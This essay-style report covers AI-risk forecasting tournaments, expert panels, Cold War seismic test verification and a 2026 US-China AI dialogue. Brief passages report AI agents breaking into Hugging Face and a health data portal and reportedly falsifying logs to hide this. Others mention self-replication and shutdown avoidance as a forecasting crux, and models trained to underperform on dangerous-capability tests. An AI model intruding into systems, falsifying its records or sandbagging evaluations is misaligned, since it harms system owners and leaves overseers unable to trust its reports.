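The AI specialists and superforecasters hardly converged. The median specialist ended with a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster ended with 2.13% and 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look harder for confirmation of their views when no result is likely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future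 but not for the next few years, which fits this explanation.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
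| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists had expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2030, while the superforecasters had expected it in 2035. Dividing the specialists' probabilities for the four results by the superforecasters' gives likelihood ratios of between two and four in the specialists' favour. If the results were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so the combined ratio is probably much closer to four.

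Specialists did worse on green technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Specialists predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists may expect their own fields to advance quickly, which would have made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

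Participants who were more accurate about the near future were no more or less worried about 2100. A participant surprised by the Olympiad result should have expected faster progress afterwards, but had little reason to adopt the specialists' view of extinction.

### Sceptics and the concerned

Some readers of the results suspected that participants had not spent long enough on AI or had not understood each other. In April and May 2023 the institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and other people familiar with AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of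 the concerned participants.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity would not recover, by 2100. The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%.

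Even that five-point fall overstates how far the sceptics persuaded anyone. Six of the concerned lowered their forecasts, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they could have learned without the debate. Another gave a reason closer to the subject of the debate, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

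Misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group, because each could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

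Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived. Both starting points are reasonable lessons from history, and eight weeks of argument did not convince either group that its own was wrong.

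Small changes of mind don't prove that forecasters are stubborn, because a very confident forecaster has to expect to stay confident. Under Bayes' rule, the average of the estimates that people expect to hold in future must equal their current estimate. Someone who puts the probability of an event at 0.1% therefore cannot also see more than a 10% chance of moving to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already adds 0.1% to the average.

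### What would have changed their minds

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", mostly events before 2030 that might change somebody's estimate of the risk. For the most promising cruxes, participants forecast how likely the event was and what their estimate of the risk would be if it happened. The researchers then worked out what each participant's estimate would be if the event did not happen. The table gives medians for six cruxes. *Alignment* is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.

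| Event by 2030 | Chance of it (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk estimate (if it happens / if not) | Sceptics' risk estimate (if it happens / if not) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers become less worried | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters become more worried | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
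| War between major powers | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| New technology that could cause human extinction | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| US economic growth averages over 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, but they would have raised their estimate of the danger tenfold if testers had found an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, which they thought very unlikely. The concerned group gave this a 25% chance, but their median estimate would have been about the same either way, perhaps because theoretical arguments had already convinced them of the danger. By the researchers' measure, learning whether testers had found such an AI would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the groups. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face does not settle whether an AI can copy itself and avoid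 shutdown.

Both groups would have changed their forecasts a good deal if people they trusted had done so first. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a respected colleague's change of mind suggests that new evidence has appeared, not because people want to conform. Responding this way is sensible for an individual, but if every analyst in a ministry waits for the others, evidence could accumulate without anyone revising the forecast.

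The collaboration involved only 22 people, whom the institute chose because they disagreed strongly, so it is weak evidence about people with less settled views. It also measured agreement rather than accuracy. Most of the questions will have answers in 2030, when it may become clearer which group better predicted AI's progress.

### The expert panel, 2025–2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In a survey that closed that December, it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating"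 progress.

A reader pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in all. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which those models had not solved. A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20, so luck is an unlikely explanation for a single model's score. But the question counted the best score of any model, which makes a lucky high score more likely.

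Within weeks, AI also came close to another of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026. The research group METR measures AI models by how long the software tasks they can complete would take a human expert. In late April 2026, the best model could do tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

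In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings. METR had estimated that task length doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and at that pace AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The median expert was therefore forecasting a marked slowdown. Trends do end, but individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament had not beaten a rule that extended them.

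Long-range expectations moved much less. The institute repeated a question from its first survey about how much AI would affect society by 2040. Answers used forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people stayed within one point of their first answer. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI by more in 2022, moved about twice as far as the experts, though the survey data are not enough to establish that past errors were the reason.

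The panel's median date for AGI, if it arrives before 2100, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. It gave no earlier panel date under this definition, so it is unknown whether the benchmark surprises brought the date forward. A modest change would be defensible, because AI can do well on programming tests and still be far from able to do every office job.

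The AGI question was also worded unusually, in that panellists had to say whether more than half of them would eventually agree that AGI existed. This gives the Forecasting Research Institute a way to settle a vague question, but it makes the panel the judge of its own forecast. Forecasts of the panel's opinion are also easy to misreport. A panellist who expects a quarter of the panel to call progress "rapid" has not given a 25% chance that it will be rapid. The institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, after readers objected to how it had described one such question.

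The next survey, in May and June 2026, collected many forecasts of harm under specified scenarios of AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. Using scenarios helps separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous it will be.

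### Forecasters who grade themselves

The AI Futures Project is a small American group under Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027. The group has since publicly recorded changes to its forecasts. In December 2025 it released a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had, mainly because the group now expected less help from partly automated research. The following February it graded its predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. At that speed, the scenario's superhuman programmer would arrive about a year late, in early 2028.

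The group moved its dates earlier again in April 2026, by more than a year, after AI models had improved faster than it expected on long tasks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) reports that the group's dates had become only slightly earlier, but that a better forecasting model and more evidence had made it somewhat more confident. The previous version of the model relied mainly on METR's task lengths, and the new one also includes how much AI speeds up work and how much revenue it earns. If those measures are partly independent, greater confidence is reasonable even though the dates barely changed.

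These forecasters have a stake in their predictions, because their project is known for saying that powerful AI will come soon and campaigns for policies that make most sense if it does. Yet within a few months the project moved its dates both earlier and later, and explained why each time. It could do so because it had given dates and defined fairly precisely what they were for. Its "Automated Coder" is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. Outsiders would struggle to observe that preference, but they can check the project's intermediate predictions.

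### Training officials and analysts

The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a forecasting competition that American intelligence funded from 2011 to 2015, tested training on thousands of volunteers. It randomly assigned some to a course of less than an hour that taught techniques such as starting from how often similar events had happened before. Across four years, the trained forecasters' errors, measured as the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, were about 6 to 11% smaller than those of untrained forecasters. The gain was modest, but few interventions this short have such lasting effects. Working in teams also improved accuracy.

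Similar training may help officials. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman analysed more than 60,000 probability judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. When they were 90% sure a statement was true, it was true only about 58% of the time. Two minutes of training, which warned them how overconfident earlier groups had been, noticeably improved their judgements.

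Friedman also found that officials tended to give too much probability to whichever statement they were judging. If one official were asked whether China will overtake America in AI and another whether it will stay behind, their probabilities might therefore add up to more than 100%. A government could easily check for this by asking the question both ways.

Intelligence agencies have put more effort into structured methods. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed to stop analysts from collecting evidence for a favourite theory. Analysts list every plausible hypothesis, mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The method seems well suited to correcting doctrinal forecasts.

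Trials of analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts mark how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, have been disappointing. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues found that the method reduced bias towards an initial theory only among people with no experience as analysts. In 2018 David Mandel and colleagues found that analysts who had just learned the method were slightly less accurate than untrained colleagues from the same intake. One likely weakness is that the marks can hide how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis. If one forecast gave a rival a 5% chance of building a model close to the leader's and another gave it a 60% chance, the arrival of such a model might get the same mark as evidence that hardly distinguished the two forecasts.

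Mandel and his colleagues did much better by correcting the analysts' answers afterwards, which did not require anyone to change their mind. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. But averaging mainly cancels errors that differ between analysts. It would have done little for a CIA office in 1949 where nearly everybody expected a Soviet bomb in 1953, or for Team B, whose organisers had picked members with the same view.

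### Can volunteers stand in for a government?

The published report on the 2023 collaboration identifies participants only by aliases, and the institute paid them by the hour regardless of what they concluded. They could have changed their minds with little risk to their reputations or income, but they hardly did. People can evidently hold to a forecast despite arguments against it, even when nobody's career or budget depends on it.

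The superforecasters may also have had a stake in their forecasts, since they have a reputation for not being swayed by dramatic stories and may want to keep it. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* made the fair point that people who devote themselves to AI safety have much to lose by doubting the danger, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history. A superforecaster could raise an estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 2 or 3% without losing much.

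Strong political views do not seem to make ordinary people much worse at learning from evidence. Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, tested rival theories about ideology and rigid beliefs in two American studies with 6,181 participants and found only very small, inconsistent effects. So a government that clings to a doctrine may do so less because its members are dogmatic than because of what their jobs reward.

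Experimenters can also change people's incentives. John Bullock and colleagues showed in 2015 that small payments for correct answers, and for admitting ignorance, greatly narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans on questions of fact. Some of the apparent disagreement had come from people supporting their party rather than saying what they believed. A government that published its forecasts of a rival under its own name would instead have an incentive not to admit errors, because doing so could lose it votes or money.

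The best evidence from inside a government is more encouraging. In 2014 Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts gave numerical probabilities. The forecasts were very good, and the analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on matters important to policy. But most of the forecasts covered fairly short periods, and neither these analysts nor Friedman's officials, who were answering survey questions, had to defend a policy that depended on their forecasts. A minister who has promised voters a two-year lead over China might forecast just as well in a survey and still repeat the promise.

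## How rival governments can give each other evidence that is believed

A minister who is willing to revise a forecast still needs evidence, and much of it has to come from the rival. Governments have reasons both to exaggerate their progress and to hide it. A country that is behind in AI may claim to have caught up in order to get better terms. A country that is ahead may hide its best model to protect its methods or avoid provoking a faster race. A company that trained its model on smuggled chips has a reason to say it needed very few.

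Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a rival's laboratories have caught up with their own. If there is an 80% chance that the rival would claim to have caught up whether or not it had, the claim has a likelihood ratio of one and the officials should stay at 20%. Now suppose the rival publishes the weights of a model that matches the officials' best model in tests the officials run themselves. If a rival that had caught up would do this 20% of the time, and a rival that was behind could do it only 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 20 and the officials should move to 83%. If the rival publishes nothing, they should drop only to about 17%, because even a rival that had caught up would usually keep its model private.

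Publishing the model is informative because a country that was behind could hardly do it. The same reasoning applies to other costly signals. A government can spend resources immediately, for instance by moving troops, or make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, tested both kinds of signal on members of Israel's parliament. Both changed how resolved the legislators thought another state was, and had the same effect on the public.

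### How prior views change a signal

The standard theory of costly signals assumes that everyone who sees the same costly act will draw much the same conclusion. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested this in *The Price of Peace* with two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 agreement, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least, so the signal polarised opinion.

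Kertzer and his colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the habit of accepting evidence that fits one's beliefs and dismissing evidence that doesn't. But, as in the death penalty experiment, some of this pattern could come from careful reasoning. Suppose a trusting person thinks there is a 60% chance that Iran wants peace, and that a peaceful Iran would be three times as likely to accept the limits as a hostile one. The deal should raise their estimate to 82%. A suspicious person starts at 20% and thinks a hostile Iran would be as likely as a peaceful one to sign, because it wants to escape sanctions, so their estimate should stay at 20%. The gap between their estimates grows from 40 percentage points to 62.

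A government that wants to reassure a rival has to anticipate how the rival's sceptics will explain a gesture away, and choose one that their explanation doesn't fit. If American officials think Beijing talks about AI safety only to slow American companies down, another Chinese speech about safety will not change their minds, but a rule that cost Chinese companies money might. The *Qiushi* article of November 2026 came with no such rule.

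Reassurance may also be harder to convey than a threat. In *Quick on the Draw*, Kim (2022) ran a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, who took other states' aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but doubted the sincerity of conciliatory ones. If officials think the same way, they will believe evidence of a rival's military AI more readily than evidence of its restraint.

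These experiments were about what a rival wants, and most of the participants were ordinary citizens. Evidence about what a rival can build is easier to check, because someone who doubts a model's ability can run the model, while nobody can test Iran's motives. The American armed services accepted satellite photographs of Soviet missile bases while still disagreeing about Soviet aims.

### Seismometers near the Soviet test site

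In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Senate did not ratify the treaty, but both governments said they were observing it. From 1981 the American government repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations, based on readings from seismometers outside the Soviet Union. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined it, but President Reagan declined.

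van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain why the distant readings were misleading. Seismologists measured the strength of the waves from an explosion and converted it to a yield with a formula, which they had fitted to American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. Hot rock beneath those sites absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries waves much better, so an explosion there looked bigger than it was. The Americans had known of this problem since 1965, when the Nevada formula put an 80-kiloton test in Alaska at 300 kilotons.

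In 1977 an Air Force review panel accepted that it needed to correct for the effect of the rock on seismic readings. To avoid underestimating any Soviet test, it chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested. Because wave strength is measured on a logarithmic scale, half the correction still leaves an error equal to the square root of the original factor. If the Soviet site distorted readings as much as the Alaskan one, by a factor of 3.75, a legal 150-kiloton test would still have looked like about 290 kilotons (150 × √3.75).

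On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. According to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (1987), researchers from three American universities set up the first Soviet station on 9 July.

The Soviet leadership formally backed the project that same day. In *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), the Communist Party's Central Committee told the foreign ministry to inform Washington of its support, and ordered the propaganda department to arrange an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from a station, with American scientists on camera. Moscow clearly wanted publicity, but its motives did not affect the recordings.

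The stations recorded ground movements. American seismologists had previously relied on regional recordings from Iran, Afghanistan and India, and the waves had to cross geologically active country to reach the instruments there, according to a grant description on Grantome. The new stations were much closer, one less than 100 miles from the test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *It's Encouraging*. In its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), NRDC said it would put instruments in holes 300 feet deep, where they could detect an explosion at the site as small as a few tons.

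For the first seven months the stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to record, because the Soviet halt on testing lasted until February 1987. In September 1987, the American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions. According to Cochran (1989), in *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, they wanted to show how sensitive the stations were, measure how well high-frequency waves travelled through the region, and learn to distinguish chemical explosions from nuclear ones and earthquakes.

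The project tested the claim that a ban on nuclear tests was impossible to verify. People who thought Moscow would never let foreigners monitor its test site were proved wrong when the first station opened. The technical part of the claim took longer to test. Nearby stations can detect several kinds of seismic wave that are often too weak to measure from abroad, and combining them reduces the error in estimating an explosion's size. If each of *n* independent methods is accurate to within a factor of two, their average is accurate to within a factor of 2^(1/√*n*), which is 2.0 for one method, 1.6 for two and 1.5 for three.

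The stations could not show whether earlier Soviet tests had broken the treaty's 150-kiloton limit, because seismologists needed recordings of Soviet nuclear explosions of known size to judge that. Moscow also gave up fairly little by hosting the stations while it was not testing, so hosting them was better evidence that the Soviets would accept monitoring under a test ban than that they had obeyed the treaty.

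### Who changed their minds

According to the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which had an interest in claiming credit, moderates in the House of Representatives, including Les Aspin, thought its seismic monitoring project in the Soviet Union might signal a significant change in Soviet attitudes to verification. On 8 August 1986 the House voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, the first binding test moratorium it had passed. Negotiators dropped the moratorium that autumn, shortly before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland.

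Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense in the Reagan administration, publicly criticised the project to monitor nuclear tests with seismometers. The government would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada sites only if they also watched an American test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred method. CORRTEX uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. Because engineers must drill the hole beforehand, CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test.

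In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey run 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House refused, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from there. In testimony to a House committee the next year, officials said that such stations would serve no practical purpose and that there was too little data to support the seismologists' claims.

Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the administration objected to the test ban itself and used verification as an excuse. Paine worked for NRDC, so he was not neutral. But Frank Gaffney, an opponent of the ban who had just left the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that officials who wanted to slow the ban saw the limits of CORRTEX as advantages, and he had no obvious reason to invent this. Better seismic evidence could not have persuaded officials who wanted to go on testing even if the Soviet Union was complying.

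The governments then ran joint experiments, in which each measured an explosion at the other's site. CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. American officials said the test was clearly below the limit, and the reading was within the method's margin of error. They had made less allowance for error in Soviet readings. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons.

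In February 1990 the American government's annual report on Soviet compliance no longer accused Moscow of "likely" violations, and that September the Senate unanimously approved the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, attributes this to the joint experiments, though the end of the Cold War also made it easier for Washington to accept the evidence. By then, American universities and the Geological Survey had begun a larger programme of seismic stations with the Soviet Academy, so the work started by the private project continued after the dispute that prompted it had ended.

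### What could serve as evidence about AI

An open-weight model is the closest equivalent in AI to a seismic recording of a nuclear test, because the rival's own engineers can examine it. They can use it to disprove the claim that a follower invented its test scores, but the release of DeepSeek's R1 showed that open weights don't disprove the claim that the follower copied the leader. A developer could answer that charge by letting outsiders inspect its training data or repeat part of the training, though few companies would agree to this. Publishing a capable model also makes it available to criminals.

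Government institutes can test a rival's published models without its cooperation. American and British tests replaced Washington's guesses about China's lag with estimates in months. These results can correct the beliefs of the government that pays for the tests, but Chinese officials have less reason to trust a score from an American agency. They also cannot test the strongest American models without the developer's permission, because those models are closed. Anthropic, which accuses Chinese companies of distilling its models, would be reluctant to let a Chinese institute test a model like Claude Mythos. A developer that did cooperate could supply a weakened version, or train the model to do badly on dangerous tasks.

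Americans can learn little about the safety of Chinese models from the developers' own results. According to VOA, an American government-funded broadcaster, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that Chinese developers had published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. They may have run other tests without publishing the results.

In joint testing, American and Chinese institutes would choose the tests together, run them separately on a model that both could download, and compare the scores. If the scores matched, each would have some reason to trust the other's result on a model it could not see. The 1988 nuclear experiments worked roughly this way. Allies already share such work, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. Rivals would find it harder to agree on the questions, because a good test of hacking or weapons knowledge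 reveals what its writers know and fear. They could start with harmless tasks, but matching scores on those would give them little reason to trust each other's results on the dangerous abilities that matter most.

The *International AI Safety Report* is a research review chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, including the United States and China. The report could change beliefs about what AI can do and how it might go wrong. Chinese officials would find it harder to dismiss a finding as American propaganda if China's nominee had helped review it. But the report draws on published research, so it cannot reveal a secret lead. It also soon goes out of date, and no government has to act on it.

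Unofficial dialogues can correct misunderstandings of what the other side means. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together former officials and scholars to discuss AI and national security, and have worked on a shared glossary. The glossary is useful because people dispute, for example, whether a Chinese phrase means "intelligence explosion" or "rapid progress". But the participants cannot speak for secret programmes, and Chinese participants who have to follow the Party's line may add no more information than Kennan's ten Soviet diplomats. The seismic project, which was also unofficial, had more effect than most such exchanges because it produced measurements that outsiders could check and because the Soviet leadership permitted it.

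### The American–Chinese dialogue of 2026

After Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The ministry also described a "China-US AI Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, which would next meet in November. The White House published similar terms, so both governments had publicly committed to the channel and the dialogue.

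The United States and China differed over the name of their AI dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and said that the leaders had agreed to replace "AI" with "super intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan 2026) reported this as a joint decision, although the Chinese record kept the term "AI". The name matters little, but the disagreement shows why it is safer to rely on points that appear in both accounts.

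On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

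Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, a consultant at the meeting's business forum said that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy. Trump called the outcome "joint guardrails", a phrase that does not specify what counts as an incident, how serious it must be before one government warns the other, or who receives the warning.

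Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face and, according to Australia, to a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

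Neither government had finished the domestic part by October. Trump had given his new Super Intelligence Force 120 days from 4 October to assess AI's risks and recommend what the federal government should do, so its advice was due around the beginning of February 2027. Chinese guidelines issued in October called for systems to monitor AI and respond to emergencies, but left government agencies to work out the standards and enforcement.

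Governments can also lie through the incident channel. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent inside a power company's network and think there is an even chance that it is a deliberate attack. If Washington then says it was an accident, they learn almost nothing, because an attacker would say so too. A warning that arrives before they find the agent is much better evidence. If Washington would give one after 40% of accidents but during only 2% of attacks, the warning should raise the officials' confidence that it was an accident from 50% to 95%.

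A government can send an early warning only if the company responsible notices the accident early, which OpenAI failed to do at Hugging Face. Records of an agent's actions could support a later explanation, but they might reveal how the systems involved work. They may also be unreliable, since the agents at Hugging Face reportedly falsified logs to hide their activity. The two governments could agree in advance which records to share and rehearse with an invented incident, as the nuclear powers tested their methods on planned explosions.

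### Whether better evidence makes a race worse

Proof of a rival's strength may frighten a government into moving faster. Evidence of the first Soviet atomic test contributed to the American decision to build a hydrogen bomb. Chan thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead gives him more room to approve talks on AI, so proof that China was only weeks behind might end the talks that produced it. Evidence can also give away methods. DeepSeek's description of how it trained R1 showed other laboratories how to do the same. American and Chinese officials both worry that an incident report could expose their weaknesses or what their intelligence agencies can see.

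False beliefs about a rival also speed up races. Americans planned a huge missile force partly to counter Soviet missiles that did not exist. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Paraná, 2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, argues that if each side assumes its rival will use any pause to get ahead, both will accelerate even if neither wants to. Paraná is mostly criticising American companies that invoke China to argue for more data centres and lighter rules, but the same reasoning applies to Chinese officials who interpret every American call for restraint as an attempt to contain China.

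Accurate evidence works best when a government overestimates its rival, since it should then calm that government. It works less well when a government underestimates its rival, because the mistake may be keeping the race slow. But such a mistake tends to end suddenly, as the American belief in a long atomic monopoly did. If officials measured a rival's progress every few months, they would usually see a small change each time and would be less likely to act at once because of a single shock. They could still ignore the small changes, as Jervis warned, unless they had said beforehand how much total change would make them revise their policy.

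The danger of revealing methods depends on what the governments exchange. The seismometers in Kazakhstan could measure the size of an explosion without recording anything about the bomb's design. Likewise, a shared test score could show how well a model writes software without revealing its weights or training data. A score for hacking is more sensitive, because the rival can learn from it which defences to repair and which abilities to try to match.
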